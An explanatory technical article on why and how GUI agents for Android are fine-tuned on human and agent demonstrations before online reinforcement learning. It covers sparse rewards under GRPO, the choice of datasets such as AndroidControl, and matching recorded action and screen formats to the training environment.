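# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations before online reinforcement learning for GUI agents

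## Why agents learn from demonstrations before they learn by trial and error

A GUI agent is a model that carries out instructions on a phone, website or desktop program by reading screens and taking actions such as tapping, typing and scrolling. Developers often train one in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further trains a pretrained base model to predict the actions in demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with a recorded sequence of screens and actions that fulfils it, usually performed by a person. The second stage, online reinforcement learning (online RL), trains the agent on its own attempts in a live environment, with a reward for completed tasks.

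In *Succeed or Learn Slowly*, Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld, a live Android environment with automatically checked tasks. This was a hard setting because almost none of AndroidWorld's apps appear in AndroidControl, and its instructions are short commands, while AndroidControl's are wordy. The reason to start with demonstrations from other apps is how reinforcement learning behaves when an agent hardly ever succeeds.

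### One task, step by step

*MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical phone task, which is to open the calendar and add an event for tomorrow at 3 pm. The agent receives this instruction once, at the start. At each step, it observes the current screen through a screenshot, the accessibility tree (the operating system's structured text description of on-screen elements) or both, and chooses a single action, such as launching the calendar app. Software executes the action, the phone shows a new screen, and the agent chooses again. Its next actions might be to tap the button for a new event, type a title, set the date, set the hour and save. The rollout, or one complete attempt at the task, ends when the agent issues a "finish" action or reaches a step limit.

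The agent gets feedback only at the end of an attempt, when a checker inspects the result and returns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. An agent that did everything right but saved the calendar event for the wrong time gets 0, and so does an agent that never found the calendar. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

The agent picks its actions using a policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)$, which gives the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the instruction $c$ and the history $h_t$ of what the agent has observed and done so far. Training changes the model's weights, $\theta$. The history matters because a screen shows only part of the device's state. Files, network conditions and an app's memory stay hidden, so the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the task as a partially observable decision process. Developers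 often shorten the history. Papoudakis and colleagues, for example, give their agent a list of its past actions but no earlier screens.

### Two objectives

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action $a^*$, averaged over the recorded steps in a dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,h,\,a^*) \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h, c)\big]$$

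If the model gives the demonstrated tap a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss before averaging, and if the probability is 0.01, it adds about 4.6. A language model writes its action as a string of tokens (words or word fragments), so the action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Online RL maximises the expected reward of whole rollouts $\tau$ that the agent itself produces:

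$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\;\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad R(\tau) \in \{0, 1\}$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, this expectation is simply the probability of success, averaged over tasks.

SFT trains a model on screens that the demonstrator reached, while online RL trains it on screens that it reaches itself. After SFT alone, a model can therefore do well on the recordings but badly when it operates the phone. One wrong tap can lead to a screen that no demonstration covers, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Hu and colleagues cite a standard result that, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, the worst-case total error under this drift can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ rather than $H\epsilon$. Even without drift, an agent with a 95% chance of choosing the right action at each step has only about a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right. This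 accumulation of errors is the usual argument for adding RL after imitation.

The argument for putting imitation first comes from comparing how SFT and RL update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, writes SFT and several RL methods in a common form, in which each moves the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of some output, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the outputs come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1, so the model learns something from every recorded step. In RL, the outputs come from the model and the coefficient depends on the reward.

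### Why learning stalls when success is rare

If a model samples no successful rollouts, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, and success can be extremely rare. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) estimated that a random agent had less than a $10^{-20}$ chance of earning any positive reward on a flight search form from an airline's mobile site, even with partial credit for correct fields. The form had over 200 page elements and needed at least 11 actions. A pretrained language model is far from random, since it can connect the word "calendar" in an instruction with a calendar icon's label, but it can still fail nearly every time on a long task.

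The most common RL algorithm in recent work on GUI agents makes the problem easy to quantify. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question and compares their rewards. For a GUI agent the outputs are rollouts of one task. Each rollout $i$ receives an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

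and every action in that rollout shares it. A positive advantage raises the probability of the actions and a negative one lowers it. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for straying from a reference model.)

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows what remains of the update in that case: only the penalty term, which expresses no preference among the rollouts. GRPO thus learns from a task only when its group is mixed. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

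$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the formula gives the following.

| Success probability $p$ | Chance of a mixed group | Average rollouts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | about 104 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | about 24 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | about 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | about 14 |

In the table, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.2 makes a useful group about eleven times as likely, while raising it further to 0.5 adds little. So after SFT, the agent only needs to succeed occasionally before RL begins.

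It needs to do so on many different tasks, though, and an average success rate may not show whether it does. Suppose an agent always completes 20 tasks in a hundred and never completes the other 80. Its average $p$ is 0.2, for which the formula gives 83% mixed groups, but the true figure is zero. More generally, the curve is concave in $p$, so putting the average into the formula overstates the share of mixed groups whenever success rates differ between tasks. In practice they differ a great deal. After SFT, the agent of Papoudakis and colleagues completed 38.9% of easy tasks, 9.5% of medium ones and 4.2% of hard ones. They did not use GRPO, but with groups of eight, those rates would give mixed groups at most 98%, 55% and 29% of the time, and less often the more success rates vary within each level. Xu and colleagues describe the same spread in their training, where the agent solved some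 tasks after repeated attempts and never solved others.

In the experiments of *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, groups with equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common as the agent became consistently right on some prompts and consistently wrong on others. Wasting the all-success groups does no harm, but the all-failure groups come from tasks the agent still has to learn, so *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration on hard tasks as the central difficulty.

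Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) face the same difficulty. They replace the group comparison with a learned estimate of expected reward, so they can learn from single rollouts. But on a task that the agent always fails, the estimate settles near zero and the advantages again vanish. Before the estimate settles, failures can make the actions the agent tried less likely, but they do not indicate which action would have been better.

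Denser rewards are a more serious alternative, because an agent can learn from a failed rollout if a judge scores every step. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes such a system for iPhone apps, which gives 1 point for each step a judge approves and 10 for completing the task. The advantage within a group came to depend largely on how many step points a rollout had collected, and much less on whether it had completed the task. The system also started RL from a model already trained with SFT.

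Even a group with both successes and failures provides crude guidance. *UI-Voyager* (2026) gives the example of a 30-step rollout that fails because of one wrong action at step 5, so the 29 correct actions receive no reward. Under GRPO, if another rollout in the group succeeded, all 30 actions share a negative advantage, and the update makes the 29 correct actions less likely along with the wrong one. Such errors should average out, but only over many groups.

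### The price of practice

Text-only RL can tolerate many wasted attempts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and the model generated each one without interruption. A phone agent has to wait for the phone to respond after each action. Papoudakis and colleagues report that a single step in an Android emulator (software that imitates a phone) takes 4 to 5 seconds.

A group of eight 20-step rollouts takes 160 steps, or 11 to 13 minutes of emulator time. At $p = 0.2$, the agent needs about 15 minutes of emulator time on average to get a mixed group. At $p = 0.01$, it needs between two and three hours. Each mixed group provides the signal for only one update on one task. Running emulators in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time. Papoudakis and colleagues' full RL run took about 200,000 steps across eight parallel processes. At their stated pace, that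 is about 28 to 35 hours of waiting for emulators alone. Xu and colleagues built a system that could run more than 1,000 environments at once, but they still found it "excessively time-consuming" to start online RL directly from a base model. SFT needs no emulator because the screens are already saved on disk.

### What the demonstrations have to supply

To raise $p$ from near zero, SFT has to teach the agent both the action format and how to make usable predictions of the next action. These are easy to confuse because both show up as completed tasks. The action format is the fixed syntax in which the agent must write an action so that software can execute it. Papoudakis and colleagues, for instance, require a structured record with an action type and, where needed, a target element or some text. The phone can't execute an English sentence about the calendar button, however sensible it is.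 To predict the next action, the agent must work out which button to tap on the current screen, given the instruction and the steps already taken.

A simplified calculation shows how formatting errors and wrong choices combine. Let $f$ be the probability that an action is executable and $q$ the probability that an executable action is the right one, and assume that any mistake ends the attempt. A ten-step task then succeeds with probability $(fq)^{10}$. With $f = 0.6$ and $q = 0.9$, that is about 0.002, and a GRPO group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures less than 2% of the time. Perfecting the format alone raises the success rate to about 0.35 and the share of mixed groups to about 97%. But an agent with perfect format and $q = 0.54$ also starts at 0.002, and training it on syntax would achieve nothing. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so mistakes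 reduce success less than this calculation suggests, but either formatting errors or wrong choices can cause the same low success rate.

The value of demonstrations depends on whether they teach the agent a format or what to tap. A format is the same in every app, so demonstrations from other apps can teach it, and a capable model may not need any. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, two agents that only prompted GPT-4o completed 36% and 40% of the AndroidWorld tasks used. Knowledge of what to tap is more closely tied to particular apps, so it might not carry over to others.

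Base models also differ in how much SFT they need before RL. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes a "cold-start problem" in specialised visual tasks, where a base model almost never produces a valid answer and learning under GRPO stops. But Xu and colleagues list a 27.6% success rate on AndroidWorld for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the two open models they later trained. By the formula above, an agent at that level would get many mixed groups on its easier tasks. For such a model, SFT looks more like a way to widen the range of tasks on which RL can begin, and to save emulator time, than a precondition for RL.

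### Imitation before RL on web pages

Training on demonstrations before RL predates language-model agents, and its early results were mixed. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks and demonstrated them on real websites, and the platform stored the web traffic so that others could replay it. Agents trained by imitation and RL completed a range of these tasks. But Liu and colleagues noted a year later that starting with demonstrations often failed to improve on RL alone. They attributed this to overfitting, because the demonstrations covered a small fraction of the possible pages and the agent could not generalise to the rest.

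Liu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to restrict exploration rather than training the agent to copy them. Their method turned a recording of someone forwarding an email into loose "workflows", such as clicking an email title, clicking "Forward", typing into a text box and clicking "Send". A simple exploration policy tried actions that fitted a workflow, and the successful attempts became training data for a neural network. On their harder tasks, this beat imitation followed by RL by an average of 42 percentage points, with the same network and the same ten demonstrations. On several of the hardest tasks, it still did better when the imitating agent had 1,000 demonstrations. The imitating agent often pressed "Submit" before it had ticked all the boxes, probably because "Submit" occurred in every demonstration while the boxes varied. On some simpler tasks, however, the two methods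 performed almost equally well.

Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, argued that earlier work had lacked enough data. They collected over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 small web tasks from 77 people, about 6,300 hours in total. Their agent trained on imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) at the same time, with equal weight, although they mention early evidence that imitating first might make learning more efficient. It matched the average human score across the tasks, and agents trained with only one of the two methods did much worse. Each condition was trained only once, but the gaps are large. With a thousandth of the data, roughly six hours, the agent quickly overfitted and did not do significantly better than with RL alone.

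AndroidControl has less than a hundredth as many demonstrations as that collection, but they cover many more apps. If so few demonstrations are enough to prepare an agent for RL, the base model probably learned much of what the agent needs during pretraining.

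## Choosing the demonstrations

A developer preparing an agent for RL can use a public dataset, pay people to record new demonstrations, or collect successful attempts by an existing agent. Papoudakis and colleagues used AndroidControl, a public dataset whose strengths and gaps come largely from the instructions its creators gave to the people who recorded it.

### How people recorded AndroidControl

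*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 paid annotators collected demonstrations over a year. A language model wrote generic descriptions of things an app can do, such as creating a note in a note-taking app, covering 40 categories of app. The annotators turned each description into one or more concrete tasks in any app they liked. During the last four months, they also played the parts of 20 invented people with their own jobs, hobbies and weekend plans, to make the tasks more varied.

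Because the choice of app was unrestricted, the dataset includes regional and little-known apps alongside Gmail, Spotify and Amazon. Popular apps tend to have more user-friendly interfaces and better-labelled accessibility trees, so a dataset limited to them would make the task look easier than it is.

For each demonstration, the annotator wrote a high-level instruction, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The annotator then operated a real phone through a web page that offered eight actions: click, long press, type, scroll, go home, go back, open an app and wait. Before each action, the annotator typed a low-level instruction for that step, such as "set the hours to 6". The software saved each action with a screenshot and an accessibility tree of each screen. A developer can therefore train a model to work from the high-level instruction, the low-level one,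 or both.

Li and colleagues told the annotators to make the high-level instructions detailed enough to be unambiguous, and to name the app unless it was obvious, as with Clock or Settings. One instruction is to launch the Amazon app, search for a particular brand of basmati rice and add 5 kg of it to the cart. This is close to a plan because it lists the main steps in order. A model trained on such instructions gets more practice at carrying out a plan than at making one from a short command.

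The full dataset covers 14,548 tasks. The training portion has 13,604 demonstrations in 769 apps, with 74,722 steps in total, or between five and six per demonstration. Li and colleagues held out the remaining 64 apps to test models on unfamiliar ones. The training portion covers many apps, but it averages only about 18 demonstrations for each, which can show some of what an app does but rarely all of it.

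### Two other Android datasets

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), released a year before AndroidControl, has 715,142 demonstrations, almost 47 times as many as AndroidControl. But 625,542 of these follow just 306 instructions for Google apps, or about 2,000 demonstrations per instruction. About 95% of the dataset's 30,378 unique instructions are either web shopping tasks or single-step tasks that also come mostly from shopping. When Li and colleagues counted only the demonstrations in Android apps, they found about 1,600 unique instructions, roughly a ninth of AndroidControl's total.

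The repetition should make an agent more robust on those 306 tasks. Rawles and colleagues started each recording from a random screen and used four versions of Android and eight types of device, so 2,000 recordings of one instruction show many ways of reaching the same goal. Before RL, though, an agent needs at least occasional success on many different tasks, and for that, another recording of a familiar instruction is probably worth less than a recording of a new one.

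Android in the Wild also lacks accessibility trees. It provides screenshots and the text and icon labels that software detected in them. Rawles and colleagues left the trees out because apps often provide poor ones or none, and they wanted agents that could work without them. But Papoudakis and colleagues' agent reads only text from the tree. To use this dataset, they would have had to rebuild a list of screen elements from the detected text and icons, which Rawles and colleagues call noisy and less complete.

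A third dataset, Android Instruct, is much closer to its intended test. *AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it alongside a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine apps that work offline, including a calendar, a music player and a personal finance app. The dataset has 10,500 demonstrations with 94,300 steps. For each demonstration, an annotator checked that the task was possible, explored the app and performed the task. A second annotator and an automatic judge then reviewed the recording. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only on the 726 demonstrations (6,208 steps) that came from the nine benchmark apps. Fine-tuning raised success rates on the benchmark considerably, but because the models had already trained on those apps, the gain doesn't measure how well demonstrations prepare an agent for new ones.

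| Dataset | Demonstrations | Apps | Unique instructions | Screen data | Overlap with the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 | 14,548 | Screenshots and accessibility trees | Almost no apps in common with AndroidWorld |
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | 159, plus at least 198 websites | 30,378 (about 1,600 for apps) | Screenshots with detected text and icons | Depends on the target; 87% of demonstrations are Google app tasks |
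| Android Instruct (part used for training) | 726 | 9 | At most 726 | Screenshots and structured element lists | Same apps as the AndroidLab benchmark |

AndroidControl is the natural choice of the three for an agent that reads accessibility trees and will practise in AndroidWorld, mainly because of its variety, though it is still a compromise. *AppVLM* (2025), which describes a small model for operating Android apps, ends with a call for a large, standardised dataset made specifically for app control.

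### People or agents as demonstrators

People recorded all the demonstrations in the table, but newer systems combine human recordings with rollouts by other agents. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes a desktop agent that learned from both before RL, and the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent that did the same.

People can demonstrate tasks that no current agent completes. The UI-Mate team added human recordings because automatic collection favours tasks that agents can already do and environments that are easy to set up. The Xiaomi team relied on expert annotators for its most common requests, where it wanted the greatest accuracy. The annotators recorded several routes to the same function, starting from different parts of the app. The team also collected about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption, such as expired logins, captchas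 and permission requests. Some train the agent to close a pop-up and continue, and others train it to stop and hand the phone back to the user.

Human demonstrations are slow to collect. If AndroidControl's 20 annotators worked throughout the year, each produced about 15 demonstrations a week. They needed several weeks of training before they started.

Human recordings also lack reasoning. Many agents write a short explanation before each action, and SFT needs examples of that text. According to *UI-Mate*, a teacher model (a model that produces training data for another) wrote the missing explanations while the human actions stayed fixed. Automatic checks then rejected any text that did not match the action or that revealed information the agent would not have. Even so, the explanations are guesses at why a person took an action, made after the teacher was given the action. The Xiaomi report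 warns that such text may merely justify a known action rather than derive it from the screen. AndroidControl partly avoids the problem because its annotators wrote down what they were about to do at each step.

A subtler flaw comes from screenshot timing. If the recording software takes a screenshot just before a click, the pointer may already be on the correct button, so a model can learn to find the button from the pointer instead of the page content. The UI-Mate team replaced such screenshots with earlier frames.

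Perhaps the most important gap for RL is that human demonstrations show few recoveries from mistakes. Annotators for both AndroidControl and Android in the Wild were told to avoid unnecessary actions. This gives clean examples, but they rarely show a model how to get back after opening the wrong menu. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that each recording of a successful human workflow shows only one path from one initial state, although the same control can have a different effect when the app is in another state.

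Agent rollouts are easier to produce in bulk and can include reasoning. Their quality depends on the agent and on how the rollouts are filtered. The Xiaomi team used a strong closed-source agent to reduce wasted attempts. A judge model then divided each task into smaller parts, such as searching for a product and adding it to the cart, and kept the rollout only if every part was complete. The judge's verdicts matched those of human checkers on 94% of 320 rollouts. The UI-Mate team also used its judge to remove faulty tasks, including those whose goal was already met before the agent acted.

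Keeping only successful attempts skews the data towards easy tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and succeeds on 90 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones. Even if the judge labels every attempt correctly, hard tasks make up half the attempts but only a tenth of the demonstrations. Developers can correct this by running more attempts on hard tasks, which take ten attempts per success, compared with just over one for easy tasks. This doesn't work for tasks that the agent never completes.

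An imperfect judge does the most damage on the same hard tasks. Suppose it misjudges 6% of successes and 6% of failures. (This is only an illustration, because the Xiaomi figure of 94% does not separate the two kinds of error.) Among the easy tasks, fewer than 1% of the rollouts it keeps are failures. Among the hard tasks, it keeps 9.4 successes and 5.4 failures on average, so more than a third of the demonstrations are wrong. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would hide this difference, so it makes sense to focus most human checking on tasks with low success rates.

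Successful rollouts can contain bad habits. An agent may tap the same button four times while a page loads and still finish the task. A model that imitates all four taps learns to keep tapping when it is stuck. To prevent this, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes leaving the repeated taps in the history that the model reads but never training the model to predict them. If the agent eventually escapes by pressing "Back", the model does learn that action, with the failed taps as context. This works for repetition because software can detect it easily. A needless detour or an odd way of searching is harder to detect, so the model may still copy it.

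Keeping only successful rollouts discards most attempts that went seriously wrong, so this data also contains few recoveries. The Xiaomi team collected recoveries by starting from its own model's failures. Annotators replayed a failed attempt, found the first important mistake and supplied the correct action. In a more automated version, a teacher model scored each step of a live attempt. After several low scores in a row, it took over for a limited number of steps, brought the task back on course and returned control. These demonstrations begin on the kinds of screen that the model reaches when it goes wrong. But the method suits a second round of data collection better than a first, because it needs a model that can already attempt the tasks. It also needs live devices, so it loses one of SFT's main advantages over RL.

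If a stronger agent sometimes completes the target tasks, its filtered rollouts can add demonstrations for the starting agent with little effort. If every available agent fails at a task, a person has to record a demonstration. To decide where to use each kind of demonstration, a developer needs to know which parts of the target tasks the existing data doesn't cover.

### Checking coverage before training

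Developers can find many of these gaps before training by counting. They first sample tasks from the environment where RL will take place. Someone completes each task by hand and notes the apps and types of action it needs and how the instruction is phrased. Developers then count how often each of these appears in the demonstrations. The sample should exclude tasks reserved for the final evaluation, or the choice of data will be tuned to the test.

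AndroidControl and AndroidWorld have little overlap in apps, but Papoudakis and colleagues note that their kinds of task overlap. Counting demonstrations by app category as well as by app name is therefore useful, because a dataset with none from the target's note-taking app may have many from other note-taking apps. Both counts are fairly easy for AndroidControl, because its instructions usually name the app and its "open app" actions record which one the annotator launched.

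Long presses make up only 0.2% of AndroidControl's training set, or about 150 of its 74,722 steps, but AndroidWorld regularly requires them, for example to clear text from a field. Their purpose matters as much as their frequency, since 150 long presses that open menus would teach an agent little about clearing text. All 150 are worth looking through, which would take an afternoon.

A demonstration dataset may lack some actions the agent needs. None of AndroidControl's eight actions lets the agent answer a question, but some AndroidWorld tasks require an answer. Papoudakis and colleagues used 80 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, excluding question-answering tasks, among others, partly because of the actions available to their agent. Other apparent gaps are only differences in naming or format, which a developer can fix by converting the recorded actions.

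These counts should be per task, because a task can fail if the agent lacks a single action. Suppose there are 100 target tasks of ten steps each, and 15 of the tasks need one long press. A dataset that covers every action except the long press would cover 98.5% of the steps but only 85% of the tasks.

Useful measures of instruction style are length, the share of instructions that name the app, and the share that spell out intermediate steps. Length alone doesn't show how many steps an instruction covers. Most high-level instructions in AndroidControl have between 8 and 34 words. Its low-level instructions, at 3 to 14 words, may be closer in length to AndroidWorld's short commands, but each describes only one step, while an AndroidWorld command can require many.

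Large teams run more elaborate versions of the same check. The UI-Mate team sorted its tasks into a tree, from applications down to individual operations, and collected more data for branches with little data. If a branch had many attempts but few successes, the team suspected a faulty task or environment rather than a shortage of data. It also tracked task length, so that it would notice a lack of long tasks even when it had many short ones. The Xiaomi team mapped each app's functions by hand in five levels and measured how much of the map the generated tasks covered. For a benchmark the size of AndroidWorld, a spreadsheet is probably enough to track coverage.

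A low count shows where to look first for tasks that the starting agent never completes. The agent may still have the skill, because the base model may have learned it during pretraining. Some gaps are quick to fill. At the average pace of AndroidControl's annotators, two people could record 30 examples of clearing a text field in about a week.

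## Matching the recorded actions and screens to the training environment

SFT makes particular outputs more likely after particular inputs, so it prepares an agent for RL only if both stages use the same kinds of input and output. If the demonstrations taught a model to choose from a numbered list of screen elements, but the live environment supplied only a screenshot and expected coordinates, the agent would start RL trained to produce outputs that the environment couldn't use. Papoudakis and colleagues call a shared action format "critical" for this reason, and convert every action in AndroidControl and AndroidWorld to and from a single format. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a phone agent from the manufacturer vivo, likewise use one format in all three of their training stages.

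Papoudakis and colleagues did not measure how much a mismatch would reduce performance, but an experiment outside GUI work suggests that the effect can be large. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate city streets from written directions. The model's actions were compass directions, such as "northeast", in training and relative directions, such as "slightly left", in the test. In the text-only version, the starting model chose the right action at 80.8% of test steps. Further SFT on compass directions cut this to 1.3%, while RL with the same amount of computation raised it to 91.8%. Relative directions also require the model to work out "left" from the way it is facing, but the starting model could already do that. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to help models generalise. A developer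 who writes the conversion software can avoid a mismatch in action format by making the recorded actions match the training environment's.

### From a recorded touch to an emulator command

AndroidControl stores a click as touch coordinates, with no identifier for the element the annotator meant to tap. Li and colleagues list the 24 elements on one screen, a search page in Android's Settings app. The list includes entries for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, each with a switch beside it. Suppose the instruction is to turn off Bluetooth, and the annotator touches the screen at (960, 790), in pixels from the top left corner. The conversion then has four steps.

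1. **Find the element.** Software searches the accessibility tree for elements whose boxes contain the touch. The Bluetooth switch is centred at (943, 772) and measures 188 by 225 pixels, so it qualifies. Larger elements, such as the whole page, may qualify too, so Li and colleagues take the one with the smallest area.
2. **Write the action.** The switch is eighth in the printed list. If the software numbers elements in that order, the action in *AppVLM*'s format is `{"action-type":"click","target-element":8}`. Papoudakis and colleagues use a similar format, with the target in a field called `action-extra`. Li and colleagues instead write the centre of the element: `{"action_type":"click","x":943,"y":772}`.
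3. **Train on it.** The model receives the instruction, the screen and the history, and SFT raises the probability of that exact text.
4. **Execute it live.** When the agent writes the same action in AndroidWorld, software looks up element 8 on the current screen and finds the centre of its box. It then passes AndroidWorld a click at (943, 772), which the emulator carries out.

The emulator therefore taps a slightly different point than the annotator did. This makes no difference, because Android activates an element wherever the touch lands inside it.

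An element's text may not be enough to identify it. In the example, both switches on the page are labeled "Switch", and three other elements have the text "Display". An agent that reads only text can match the correct switch to Bluetooth by comparing their positions, so the list has to include each element's position.

When converting the demonstrations, Li and colleagues don't train on clicks or long presses that match no element, but they keep them in the history for later steps. They also merge some clicks into typing actions and add a final step to every demonstration. Without the merging and dropping, the training portion would have had 88,326 steps, including the added final steps. It had 70,796, about a fifth fewer. Li and colleagues do not give separate totals for merged and dropped steps. Clicks go unmatched more often in apps with poor accessibility trees, so the dropped steps are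 unlikely to be a random sample, and it is worth counting them by app before training.

A second loss can occur when software shortens the list of screen elements. AndroidControl's training screens average 222 elements, and Li and colleagues keep only those with text, plus switches and editable fields, which usually leaves fewer than 50. If the correct target is an unlabelled icon, the filter may remove it, and SFT would then train the model to choose an element that is missing from its input.

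### What the agent reads and how it identifies a target

These agents use several combinations of input and output. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which describes a training method for web and phone agents, adds a combination that does not require an accessibility tree.

| Agent | Screen input | How a click names its target | What ends an attempt, apart from a step limit | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Text list from the tree | Coordinates of the element's centre | The agent's terminate action | Earlier actions and their outcomes |
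| Papoudakis and colleagues | Text list from the tree | Element | The environment detects success | Earlier actions |
| *AppVLM* | Screenshot with numbered boxes | Element number | The environment detects success | Last five actions |
| *GUI-Libra* | Plain screenshot | Coordinates | The agent's terminate action | Earlier actions, with short descriptions |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | Last five screenshots | Coordinates | The agent's terminate action | All earlier reasoning, summaries and actions |

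A text list suits a model that can't read images, such as the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that Papoudakis and colleagues used. It also uses far fewer tokens than a screenshot, but that doesn't guarantee a faster agent. In *AppVLM*'s comparison, a screenshot model with 3 billion parameters took 0.91 seconds per step, while a text-only Llama-3 model with 8 billion took 2.35 seconds.

The main weakness of text is that it leaves out whatever the tree does not describe. Papoudakis and colleagues' agent moved almost at random through a maze because the text gave neither the layout nor the agent's position. It also couldn't copy recipes from a photograph. A screenshot contains this information, but the model can use it only if the image it receives is detailed enough. AppVLM's base model shrinks a 2400 by 1080 screen to 896 by 896 pixels, which keeps text legible, whereas many image models shrink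 their input to 224 by 224.

Evidence on which input works better is mixed. *AppVLM* compares two agents that prompt GPT-4o in the same two steps, one with text alone and the other with text and a screenshot. The agent with the screenshot correctly predicted more of AndroidControl's recorded actions (60.8% against 56.1% on familiar kinds of task), but the text-only agent completed more AndroidWorld tasks (41.9% against 36.6%). A developer whose base model accepts both text and screenshots could test each input on a small set of live tasks before converting the whole dataset.

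AppVLM uses screenshots but still needs a good tree, because software uses the tree to draw the numbered boxes. An agent that reads plain screenshots and writes coordinates doesn't need the tree, but it has to locate targets accurately by itself. Papoudakis and colleagues chose elements over coordinates partly because their model hadn't been trained to locate targets. Li and colleagues found that language models worked equally well with element numbers and centre coordinates. They chose coordinates because these also allow taps on places missing from the element list.

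If a model writes element number 57 on a screen with 24 elements, the action is invalid, whereas wrong coordinates usually produce a valid action that taps the wrong thing or an empty space. Switching to coordinates could therefore reduce the number of invalid actions without making the agent any better. Absolute coordinates also depend on screen size, which may differ between the annotators' phones and the emulator. Element numbers look like the safer choice for a text model trained on AndroidControl, but coordinates are probably better for a recent model that already locates elements well, because they still work where the accessibility tree is poor.

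### How much history to include

An element number means little once the screen has changed, so both *AppVLM* and Li and colleagues rewrite past actions in words. For example, a click on element 8 might become "click [Search]". Software has to rewrite recorded and live steps in the same way.

AppVLM keeps only the last five actions to limit computation. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* reports gains from giving the model more history. Going from one screenshot to five raised the success rate by 1.1 percentage points. In separate comparisons, adding summaries of earlier steps raised it by 2.8 points, and replacing those summaries with full reasoning, actions and summaries raised it by 2.7. The comparisons used different starting models, so the gains can't be added together, but they suggest that written notes help more than old screenshots, perhaps because progress is hard to infer from images.

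AndroidControl's low-level instructions could serve as notes in the agent's history, but a live agent has no annotator to write them, so it must learn to write its own. *GUI-Libra* has the model write a short description with every action, and software then adds it to the history.

Recorded histories also understate how often actions fail. Li and colleagues mark each past action with its outcome, which in the demonstrations is nearly always "successful". In a live environment, an action can fail because the screen changed or the target could not be found. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) argues that a model trained only on successful steps learns to assume that every action worked, which makes later RL unstable. It proposes showing the model the screen from before an action, with a history that lists the action as already taken. The model must report that nothing changed and write a corrected action.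 This method needs no new recordings, but it covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged.

### Actions that don't match

AndroidControl demonstrations typically include a wait after the annotator opens an app. AndroidWorld already pauses for two seconds after every action, so an agent that copies the wait usually wastes a step. Papoudakis and colleagues' RL run had about 15,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, so one needless wait per attempt would take up 7.5% of the steps. A developer can delete these waits from both the training steps and the history, because the next recorded screen already shows the open app. Other waits should stay, since a slow page may need more than two seconds. *AppVLM* describes removing most waits from the live data but not from the demonstrations, which made its two training sets inconsistent. The paper gives this inconsistency as a key reason why the agent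 later matched fewer of AndroidControl's recorded actions.

AndroidControl's recordings end without an action to show that the task is complete. Li and colleagues add a "terminate" action, marked "successful" or "infeasible", to the end of each one. Each recording has one more screenshot than actions, so the added action is paired with the final screenshot. These additions make up about a fifth of the converted training steps, yet the model learned them poorly. Given high-level instructions, it chose the right action type at only 38.6% of the steps where it should have stopped, and instead scrolled at 30.7%.

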